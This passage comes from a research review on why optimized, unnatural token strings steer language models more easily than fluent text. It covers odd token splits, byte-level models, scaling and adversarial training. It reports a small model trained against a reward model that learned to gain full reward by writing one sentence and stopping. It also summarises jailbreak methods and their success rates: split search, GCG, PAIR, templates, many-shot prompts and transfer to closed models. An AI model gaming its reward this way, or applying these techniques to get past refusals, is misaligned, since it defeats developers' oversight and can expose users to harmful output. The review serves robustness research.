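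These figures are averages over random splits, but a search can look for exceptions among billions of combinations. Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time, at 526 places in 20 sentences, and measured how each split changed the loss of the base version of OLMo 2 7B on a fixed continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11, which lowers the continuation's probability by about a tenth. The most damaging split raised it by 4.02, which makes the continuation 56 times less likely. But 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely.

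The worst ways of splitting text into tokens can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94% on a task after fine-tuning with standard splits. Its accuracy fell to 6.1% when a search chose the splits, while a copy fine-tuned on random splits still scored 69.6%. Much of the weakness evidently came from the model never having seen such splits, as the untrained-region explanation predicts.

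### Readable text made of improbable tokens

These inputs read as ordinary text, but an unusual split can give them high perplexity, because perplexity depends on the tokens. Suppose a model gives the token "cat" a probability of 0.02 after "I fed the". If the input instead splits the word into "c" and "at", the model might give "c" a probability of 0.00001, because the word usually appears as one token, and then give "at" 0.3. With these invented numbers, the perplexity is 50 for the standard split and about 580 for the other.

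Unreadable text and improbable tokens should therefore be treated separately. Most optimized strings are unreadable and also made of improbable tokens, so it is hard to tell which property matters. Splitting an ordinary sentence into unusual tokens isolates the effect of improbable tokens, because the text stays readable.

Geh and colleagues found that splitting a harmful request into improbable tokens can be enough to undo a refusal. They left the wording of each request unchanged and searched only for a split that made the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably. The table shows the average score of the answers to one set of requests, from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a full and relevant answer.

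| Method | Llama 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Split chosen by search | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GCG suffix | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| AutoDAN (readable text) | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

On two of the three models, changing the split had a larger effect than adding a gibberish suffix. Geh and colleagues attribute this to pretraining being extensive enough that the meaning of a text spreads to many of its splits, while the much smaller amount of safety training affects mainly the standard one. This is another case of mismatched generalization, in which the unfamiliar input comes from how the text is split. This part of the tokenization explanation is therefore hard to separate from the untrained-region explanation.

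Zheng and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from, using text split into one token per character. The base models often understood a question but answered in garbled English, with phrases like "I aam glade tio hear". The models probably mistake the odd split for text full of typing errors. A base model continues in the same style, while a chat model has learned to answer a badly typed question in good English. If so, models read these token sequences using something they learned from real writing, which is closer to the non-robust-feature explanation than it first appears.

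Odd splits can't be the main reason that gibberish works, though. Wolf and colleagues point out that most attacks change the text but still split it in the standard way. People typing into an ordinary chat window can't choose the split, because the software does it for them. Gibberish may still break into unfamiliar fragments, as a misspelled word does, but those fragments are the tokenizer's normal output.

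Results from training against odd splits also give little reason to think that the two weaknesses are the same. Wolf and colleagues' training methods nearly eliminated attacks through splits, but on OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B, two versions made suffixes from BEAST more successful and another made them less so. BEAST's suffixes are fairly fluent, so a test with GCG would be more informative.

### Models that read bytes

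A model that reads bytes has no rare word fragments and only one way to split a text. If tokenization were the main cause, searching for unnatural inputs should help much less against such a model.

The available comparisons mostly concern accidental errors. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, including one that took bytes as input. They chose easy questions, altered them in ways that people or software might, and measured the share of its accuracy that each model lost. "Noise" includes typing errors, scanning errors and stray spaces, and "styled characters" are decorative versions of ordinary letters.

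| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Styled characters | Average of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 11% | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | – | 11% | 15% | 53% | 24% |

Reading bytes helped with spelling but made little difference overall. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer that tends to represent a word the same way with or without a capital letter or a space in front, so consistency may matter more than the size of the pieces. The comparison slightly disadvantages the byte-level model. All 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte carries less text than a word fragment, so the byte-level model saw less text. But in a check on four of the models, Altıntaş and colleagues found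 that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

Newer designs do better. *H-Net*, the byte-level model introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns how to group bytes into larger units. On altered versions of a four-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, it averaged 38.6%, compared with 32.3% for the better of two token-based models with similar training. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a byte-level code model with 7 billion parameters solved 26.2% of programming problems in normal conditions, fewer than its token-based counterparts, but held up much better when the prompts changed, solving 18.7%. The largest differences came from changes in spacing and indentation, which can alter the tokens a good deal without changing the meaning.

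Extra training doesn't always remove the handicap. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) gave a token-based Llama model and a byte-level model derived from it ten rounds of training on altered text. On text with spaces between the characters, the byte-level model's score rose from 48.8 to 56.1, while the token-based model's stayed at 46.6.

Byte-level models tend to cope better with messy text, sometimes by a wide margin. But a model that copes well with typing errors could still be easy to steer with a string that a search has tailored to it, because the search chooses changes for their effect on the model rather than at random.

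### Attacks on characters

Early work suggests that reading text character by character gives a model little protection against a deliberate attack. *HotFlip* used gradients to choose which letters to change in news articles, and it misled a character-level classifier on 98% of them when a wrong answer counted at any confidence level. In a related test, changing about 4% of the characters was enough on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology.

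*HotFlip* also argues that character-level models might be *more* fragile than word-level ones. A simple word-level model treats every word outside its vocabulary as the same unknown word, so it can't tell misspellings apart and a search gains nothing by trying different ones. A character-level model computes a separate representation for each misspelling, which may happen to resemble that of a different word.

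Choosing an output is harder than misleading a classifier. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried to make a translation model replace one word of its English output with a word they chose, which is closer to steering. They did this by altering characters in the German, French and Czech source sentences. In one case, they misspelled the German word for a psychotherapist, and the translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath". The search could alter at most a fifth of the characters and couldn't turn a word into another real word, so it couldn't simply substitute a word with the new meaning.

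The attack was far more successful when the target word was already likely. The success rate for the word the model ranked hundredth at that position was less than a tenth of the rate for the word it ranked second. Bhargava and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in Falcon. Some control over the output is therefore possible without subword tokens in the input, though forcing one word in a translation is much less control than forcing a whole sentence in a chatbot's reply. The translation model was also small and older in design, and it still produced its output as whole words.

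### The missing comparison

No study found so far has used the same optimized search to force the same outputs from a byte-level and a subword language model. The models from Altıntaş and colleagues would suit this comparison because they differ only in their tokenizers. They haven't had safety training, but forcing harmless sentences doesn't require any.

The main difficulty in comparing a token-level model with a byte-level one would be giving both searches the same choices. A 20-token input to a model with 128,000 tokens allows about 2.6 million single-token swaps. The same text might take 80 bytes, which allow only about 20,000 single-byte swaps, so an ordinary search could do worse on the byte-level model because it has fewer swaps to choose from. In a fair test, the search would edit the text itself, replacing one short piece at each step with another from a shared list, and the result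 would then be converted into tokens for one model and bytes for the other.

The researchers would run the search twice for each target sentence, with and without a limit on fluency, and use a separate model to score fluency for both. The gap is the difference between the two success rates. Tokenization would account for most of the gap if it were 40 percentage points in the subword model and 10 in the byte-level one, and for almost none of it if it were about 40 in both.

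### Strings made of common tokens

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from unnatural strings that use neither rare tokens nor odd splits. In Thompson and colleagues' "dog" series, a string of only common words and symbols produced 78% of the gain in control. The other 22% may not be due to tokenization either, because the later strings also had more freedom in how they combined their tokens.

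Other results also suggest that the way text is cut into tokens is not the whole explanation. Geiping and colleagues obtained the exact refund sentence with a string made only of words. Melamed and colleagues found gibberish that worked on a model whose vocabulary has no word fragments. Duan and colleagues' strings conveyed information to GPT-4o, which splits text differently from the models used in the search, so they can't have relied on the quirks of one vocabulary.

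The rare tokens in Melamed and colleagues' optimized prompts don't settle whether rarity makes steering easier, since a search that ignores frequency would pick many rare tokens anyway. A direct test would run GCG with only the few thousand most common tokens, require prompts to keep the tokenizer's standard split, and compare its success with that of an unrestricted search. Geiping and colleagues ran a similar test with restricted vocabularies, but they chose tokens by type of character, not by how often the model had seen them.

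Tokenization probably accounts for only a small part of the gap when the goal is to make the model output an arbitrary sentence. It may matter considerably more for jailbreaks, where both glitch tokens and odd splits weakened refusals in text that was otherwise unchanged. To exploit odd splits, an attacker has to send tokens directly to the model, which anyone running an open model can do. Glitch tokens are easier to use because ordinary typed text can contain them.

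## Do larger models and more training data close the gap?

Most controlled experiments on unnatural sequences used open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models trained on more text might be harder to steer with any input. The advantage of unnatural inputs over fluent ones might also shrink, which is a separate possibility, though studies often merge the two.

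A larger model can be harder to steer without the gap closing. Suppose a search succeeds on a small model 80% of the time with unrestricted strings and 60% with fluent ones, and on a large model 40% and 20% of the time. The gap is 20 percentage points on both models, but it is larger on the large model when measured as a ratio, because unrestricted strings work twice as often as fluent ones there and only a third more often on the small model. Measuring the gap requires attacking models of several sizes with both kinds of input under the same limits. Most studies of scale use one attack, or several that differ in more than fluency, so they are more informative about overall difficulty than about the gap.

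### What each explanation predicts

If the search-space explanation is right, larger models and more training data should leave the gap roughly unchanged. The number of possible strings depends on the vocabulary and input length, not on model size. A better model predicts real text more accurately, so fewer strings count as fluent, but the effect is small. If the average perplexity of 12-token extracts fell from 40 to 30, the best fluent score in the earlier toy model would drop from 9.4 to 9.0, compared with 16.1 for unrestricted strings. A larger model might be harder to steer with any short input, but that would make both fluent and unrestricted searches less effective.

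Under the untrained-region explanation, more data helps only as far as the model generalizes from it. Ten trillion training tokens contain about $10^{13}$ overlapping strings of 12 tokens. That is one in $10^{43}$ of the $10^{56}$ possible strings, and no realistic amount of text will make that fraction more than negligible. But a model can learn how to treat garbled text without seeing every garbled string, and a larger web collection contains more broken markup and badly scanned documents to learn from.

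The gap should grow if larger models understand more kinds of strange input and their safety training doesn't keep up. Something like this happened between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with requests in Base64, and Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone wouldn't fix such failures.

Under the non-robust-feature explanation, scale could either widen or narrow the gap. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps prediction, and more data makes weaker patterns detectable. Suppose a word goes with the right answer 50.5% of the time. With 1,000 examples, chance typically moves that figure by 1.6 percentage points, so the pattern is too weak to detect. With 40,000 examples, chance typically moves it by only 0.25 points, and a model can begin to use the pattern. Scale could therefore give an attacker a larger number of fragile patterns to exploit, but it could also help the defender, because a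 model with many independent clues relies less on each one.

If the tokenization explanation is right, more training data should narrow the gap but not close it. A token that occurs 50 times in 300 billion tokens of text would occur about 3,000 times in 18 trillion tokens of similar text, so many rare tokens should become ordinary, unless developers also enlarge the vocabulary. Nonstandard splits would stay just as unfamiliar, because the tokenizer splits the additional text in the standard way too.

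### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first released in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked classifiers built from two families of open models. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models they used, from a newer and stronger family made by Alibaba, range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and were trained on 18 trillion tokens. To turn each model into a classifier, they replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, which left the smallest Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples.

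There were six classification tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 would answer harmful questions.

Each attack added a suffix to the input. GCG optimized ten tokens separately for every example. A baseline kept drawing ten random tokens until a set worked or the budget ran out. BEAST built a 25-token suffix from tokens to which a small language model assigned high probability. An attack counted as a success only if the model had been right beforehand, so small models' ordinary mistakes didn't count against them.

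Larger models resisted attacks better in some tasks but not in others. On film reviews, GCG changed the smallest Pythia model's answers almost every time, but the largest model's less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In the word-length task, size seemed to make no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, didn't help on spam, and had no clear benefit on helpfulness. Howe and colleagues saw similar behavior with the other attacks.

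Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the spam result, since even the smallest model classified 98% of the e-mails correctly. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models learn to ignore strange suffixes in general, because that should have helped in every task. The non-robust-feature explanation fits the differences between tasks better, since each dataset has its own shortcuts, although the experiment didn't look for them.

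Increasing attack compute had a much steadier effect than changing model size. Success rose smoothly with attack compute for every size, family and method. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of search to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each round uses more compute on a larger model because the search has to run that model. Howe and colleagues therefore also measured attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. By that measure, larger models usually took more compute to attack, and extra attack compute often raised success slightly less.

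### What adversarial training does at different sizes

Deployed models normally undergo some safety training, so the researchers repeated the attacks after adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model on 200 new examples and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

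Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round used more. Small models improved in proportion as training went on, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on the cost by reanalysing the released data for eight Pythia classifiers. The compute needed to bring GCG's success rate to 10% or less, while keeping ordinary accuracy within two percentage points, grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

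$$C_{\text{defense}} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining on a fixed amount of text costs about ten times as much, so the defense takes a smaller share of the total. The figure is specific to these experiments, in which the training recipe changed with model size and the attack used for training was also the one used for testing.

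An attacker can spend more too. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute $A$ it took to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training $D$. On a log-log plot, the slope was below 1 for every model, which corresponds to

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would increase the compute needed for the attack by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would more than offset the extra training. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favor, so a sufficiently large model might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters.

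Larger models also evidently generalized further from the attacks they had seen in training, but not very far. After training against suffixes, large classifiers resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through the text better than small ones did, but none reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. This pattern is what we would expect if the untrained-region explanation is right.

The comparison between GCG and BEAST is the closest these experiments come to measuring the gap. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, roughly in proportion, so there is no sign that scale reduces vulnerability to one attack faster than to the other. But BEAST is a poor stand-in for fluent text here. The model that chose its tokens for the Pythia attacks had only 14 million parameters, and although BEAST's suffixes passed a perplexity filter, one of the published examples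 ends in word fragments. BEAST was also allowed 25 tokens, compared with only ten for GCG.

### Jailbreaks on larger chat models

Size had a more consistent effect on StrongREJECT, where each larger Qwen2.5 chat model was more resistant to GCG. Howe and colleagues suspect that these results differ from the classifiers' because the chat models had undergone safety training, and larger models may learn more from each training example. The small models also refused less before any attack, and a model that barely refuses is easily pushed into complying. The least reliable one declined only 56% of the harmful questions without an attack, compared with 98% for the largest.

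*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports lower success on larger models and suggests that their losses are harder to search. If so, larger models may have just as many effective strings, but the search may fail to find them. The paper also reports that checking only whether a reply starts agreeably greatly overstates success compared with GPT-4o's judgment. Cakar and colleagues found that success fell with size among Gemma models and was negligible at 12 billion parameters. However, they detected refusals by searching for set phrases, and the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, became incoherent under attack, so the scoring may explain part of the trend.

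None of these results includes a fluent attack on the same models for comparison, but Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Risk Under Pressure*. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with GCG, with PAIR, which uses a model to rephrase the request, and with JailBroken, which wraps the request in one of eight ready-made templates, most of them in plain English. Each attack had ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how much computation, in trillions of operations, it needed to succeed on half the requests.

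| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | JailBroken success | GCG compute | PAIR compute | JailBroken compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 400 | 39 | 23 |

GCG's success rate fell 26 percentage points between the smallest model and the largest, while PAIR's fell two. In this range, scale made the models more resistant mainly to gibberish, so unnatural text lost whatever advantage it had over a language model's rewriting and then became less effective.

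The compute columns exaggerate the change. GCG's compute rose 20-fold, but nearly all of it goes to running the target, and the largest model is about 15 times as big as the smallest. The number of steps therefore rose by only about a third. Much of PAIR's compute goes to the language model that writes the prompts, which stayed the same throughout.

GCG also ran for only ten rounds with 128 candidate strings in each, so it tested 0.5% as many strings as in Zou and colleagues' runs. A search this short will look less effective on any model that takes longer to break. The results therefore show that short GCG runs work less well on larger models, but not how much less effective the best unnatural string is on them.

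Training can change the comparison as much as size does. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is available at several stages of its training. Before any chat training, GCG and the readable attack, PAIR, both succeeded every time. After fine-tuning on example conversations, GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and PAIR on 42%. After further training on preferences, GCG rose to 52% and PAIR to 75%. PAIR's lead grew from zero to 23 percentage points with no change in model size.

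A version of Qwen3 4B trained by reinforcement learning to be safer changed in the opposite direction. PAIR's success fell from 98% on the ordinary version to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in natural language, so it would not have covered GCG's strings. That fits the untrained-region explanation and accounts for the lack of protection against GCG, but it doesn't explain why the model became easier to attack with gibberish.

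Some readable attacks work better on larger models. Canale's review of earlier findings includes many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Larger models needed fewer examples before they complied too, presumably because they pick up patterns from context better. The review also includes a 2024 benchmark in which model size had no relation to jailbreak success within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

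### Models that score text

Refusals complicate all these jailbreak results because larger chat models often have better safety training. Models that score text, such as reward models, don't have this problem. A reward model rates answers so that developers can train a chat model to produce better ones, and an attack succeeds if it raises the score of a bad answer.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared two ways of editing a text to raise its score. One used gradients to propose new tokens, as GCG does. The other used a language model that fills in blanks to propose tokens that suited the context. Both could test 256 versions per step for up to 512 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of edits for models without adversarial training, with failed attempts counted as 512 edits.

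| Model | Task | Gradient-guided edits | Edits that suit the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (about 0.1B) | Finding relevant passages | 100%, 16 edits | 100%, 34 edits |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Ranking passages | 98%, 62 edits | 94%, 88 edits |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rating answers | 95%, 94 edits | 99%, 49 edits |

Gradient-guided edits worked in half as many steps on the smallest model but took nearly twice as many on the largest. The three models also do different jobs and come from different families, so this result isn't clear evidence that the gap closes with scale. Tamber and colleagues also didn't measure fluency, and a text can become quite strange after 49 individually plausible changes.

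Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then tried them on solutions to new problems. On Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92 out of 1. On the 7-billion version it rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and on a 7-billion model from Qwen it fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

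Tiwari and colleagues see the Skywork results as a sign that scale provides some defense. It is at least as likely that the search failed. Even on the solutions used for optimization, the best 100 tokens lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.66 to 0.44, so adding nothing would have worked better. The search adjusted probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and gradually forced each position to settle on one, and it may have got stuck. Each test also used only eight solutions.

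The same Qwen model gave high scores to fluent text that solved nothing. The researchers trained a small language model to write solutions, with the Qwen model's score as its only reward. Within 100 training steps, the score reached 1.0 while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The small model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

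However, the two attacks weren't equally difficult. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so the inserted tokens had to change how it judged a mistake that was still there, while the language model could leave out the mathematics. The result therefore can't show that fluent strings are stronger in general, but it does show why resistance to optimized tokens is weak evidence of robustness.

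### More data without a larger model

Developers usually increase model size and training data together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Howe and colleagues found that size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. They attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and partly to Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by larger models. The two families differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that explanation.

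The broadest attempt to separate the two factors comes from image recognition. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Taken alone, ten times as much data went with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. Models with more data also tended to be larger, though, and a fit with both factors gave

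$$\mathrm{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 137.67$$

where ASR is the attack success rate in percent. By this formula, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, an increase of more than 18,000-fold, lowers the success rate by only two points. A tenfold larger model lowers it by 12.5. The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models with about 155 times as many did slightly worse.

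These attacks were color changes, overlaid shapes, altered styles and similar distortions. Zimmerli and colleagues did not use gradients to optimize any of them, and they resemble typing errors more than GCG strings. A model could become better at recognizing distorted images and remain just as easy to fool with a change optimized against that model.

Research on search engines provides some evidence that coping with unfamiliar text and resisting deliberate attacks are different abilities. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained small models to match queries with passages, using between 30,000 and 480,000 examples. More data steadily improved performance on unfamiliar topics and kinds of text, and helped more there than on familiar ones. Robustness to such attacks followed a much noisier trend, which became regular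 only after adversarial training. These models apparently learned from ordinary data to cope with unfamiliar text more dependably than with text designed to mislead them.

### Two theorems about data and size

There are theoretical reasons to expect this difference. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an idealized task. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from one of two bell-shaped clouds, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and the classifier has to decide which one. Each number is very noisy but carries a little information. With the right amount of noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn a rule that is correct 99% of the time.

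Now let an opponent shift every number by up to $\epsilon$. To do noticeably better than guessing, any learning method needs a number of examples of at least about

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but the opponent can direct all of them towards the wrong answer, so their effects add up. For an image of 10,000 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 100. The requirement applies even to methods designed for robustness, so a model can have plenty of training data for ordinary accuracy but far too little to withstand an attack.

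The result depends on the kind of data. In a related task where every number is originally +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that one example is enough if the classifier first rounds each number back to +1 or −1. Text is also made of discrete units, but rounding doesn't protect it because the attacker replaces whole tokens.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a corresponding result about model size. They considered a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, and asked how steeply its output must change as the input moves. The maximum steepness, called the Lipschitz constant, is at least about

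$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ examples of dimension $d$ takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly $nd$. For a million examples of dimension 1,000, that is a million parameters versus a billion. The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits them with error below the noise level, that its parameter values aren't enormous, and that the inputs follow a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

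Together, the theorems suggest that robustness needs more data and that fitting that data smoothly needs a larger model. If the formula applied to language models, adding text without adding parameters would make a smooth fit harder. Pythia 12B was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5 7B on about 2,600. If the dimension were the same for both, the formula's lower limit on steepness would be about ten times as high for Qwen2.5.

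It probably doesn't apply directly. Language models are trained on most of their text only a few times and don't memorize all of it, so they don't fit it more closely than its natural unpredictability allows. Also, smoothness only limits how fast the output changes between nearby inputs. GCG's strings are far from ordinary text, and even a very smooth function can take any value far from the data.

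### Current leading models

Outsiders can't run GCG directly on the leading closed models. The most recent public evidence found so far is the June 2026 test by Hofer and colleagues, who reused strings optimized on Qwen3 4B. The table shows the results for strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3 4B.

| Model | Strings fitted to one task | Strings fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
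| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen3 family, strings fitted to one task lost more than half their effect on the 32-billion-parameter model, but the effect barely fell further on the 235-billion-parameter one. The loss therefore seems to come more from moving to a different model than from larger models being harder to steer. Strings fitted to many tasks lost their effect more gradually, so scale may have some effect. The two larger models are also hard to compare by size because the 235-billion-parameter model uses only 22 billion parameters for each token.

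The drop is much steeper between families, but when a string optimized on Qwen3 fails on GPT-5, we learn little about the best string for GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues could adapt readable injections to GPT-5 itself. Even the 5% success rate of those injections is partly misleading, because at least one of four separately optimized injections succeeded in 30% of the cases.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. A developer could find out whether these still have the underlying weakness by running the same token search on several sizes of one model, with and without a fluency limit. Until someone publishes that test, the low success of strings borrowed from other models could mean either that the gap has closed or that outsiders can no longer measure it.

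## Does training on unnatural sequences close the gap?

Ordinary training data contains almost no optimized gibberish, no matter how large the dataset is. Adversarial training adds some. Developers attack the model, train it to respond properly to the attack inputs, and repeat. If unnatural sequences steer models more easily because of gaps in training, adversarial training should remove at least part of that advantage.

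### A minimum over weights of a maximum over inputs

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an opponent has made the most damaging change to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of inputs the opponent may turn $x$ into, such as the same request followed by any 20 tokens, and $\ell$ is high when the model misbehaves. Suppose one set of weights gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to a plain request and 90% of the time after the worst suffix, while another gives one 3% and 20% of the time. The first set has the lower loss under ordinary training, and the second has the lower loss under adversarial training.

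The method takes much more computation for text than for images because of the inner maximum. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack on images, because a single step can change every pixel at once. A token search needs thousands of model evaluations. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of jailbreaks and defenses, reports that producing one GCG string for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on a data-center graphics chip.

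*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives a formula for this cost. If each training step attacks $b$ examples with $I$ rounds of GCG and tests $B$ candidates per round, the search takes

$$b\,(B+1)\,I$$

forward passes through the model. With 8 examples, 512 candidates and 5 rounds, that is 20,520 passes, compared with 16 to compute the training loss on the attacked examples. In runs modelled on those of Howe and colleagues, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that updating the weights took less than 3% of the computation. The search took the rest.

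Jain and colleagues tried to avoid the search by mixing attack prompts written by people into the training data. The models then refused plain harmful requests slightly more often, but GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. When the researchers also trained a model to make the harmful answers less likely, it answered most instructions by repeating words such as "cannot".

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2, a training method that reduces the compute needed for the search. It keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and improves eight of them at each training step with five rounds of GCG, so the search rarely starts from scratch. Training then lowers the probability of the harmful opening that each string is meant to elicit and raises the probability of a refusal. It also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours.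 Running 4,000 separate GCG searches, eight for each step, would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

### Changing embeddings instead of tokens

Continuous adversarial training is a variant that takes less compute. The opponent adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the embeddings of the request, using gradients to choose the $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer most likely. The altered embeddings don't have to match any real tokens, so a few gradient steps replace the long search. Latent adversarial training does the same to the activations in later layers.

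Swapping a token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $e'$ is the same as adding $\delta = e' - e$. If the opponent may add any vector, then

$$\max_{\delta}\, \ell(\theta; x + \delta) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{token swaps}} \ell(\theta; x')$$

and a model that withstands every perturbation also withstands every string of that length. Real training stops far short of this, because the opponent takes only a few steps and finds a strong perturbation rather than the strongest. The method therefore assumes that resistance to these perturbations carries over to real strings.

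Some theory supports that assumption. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It proves an upper limit on the model's error under attacks on the input, and this limit falls as training allows larger perturbations of the embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length is proportional to the square of the training length. If the constant of proportionality were 1, training on 20-token suffixes would protect against 400-token suffixes.

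If this kind of training works, that would be some evidence against the tokenization explanation, because the model never sees the rare tokens or odd fragments that gibberish contains. The result would fit either of the explanations that attribute the gap to training, because the perturbations take the model into regions that no text reaches and also reverse fragile patterns, which should teach the model to rely on those patterns less.

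### What should happen to the gap

If the untrained-region explanation is right, training a model on some gibberish should also protect it against gibberish made by other methods, because the model learns how to behave on a kind of input that its earlier training didn't cover. The protection should be weaker for inputs unlike the gibberish it was trained on.

If the non-robust-feature explanation is right, the strings that still work after training should be more readable. A model that no longer relies on fragile patterns leaves an attacker only the patterns that people use too. Similarly, when someone alters a picture so that an attack-resistant image classifier labels it a cat, the picture often starts to look like a cat to people.

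If gibberish steers models more easily only because there are more gibberish strings to search, training on it may make the model harder to steer with any input, but it won't change how many strings there are. Steering should then succeed less often with both gibberish and fluent text, and the difference between them should remain.

### Protection against unseen gibberish

*HarmBench* tested R2D2 with many attacks besides GCG. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model but without safety training.

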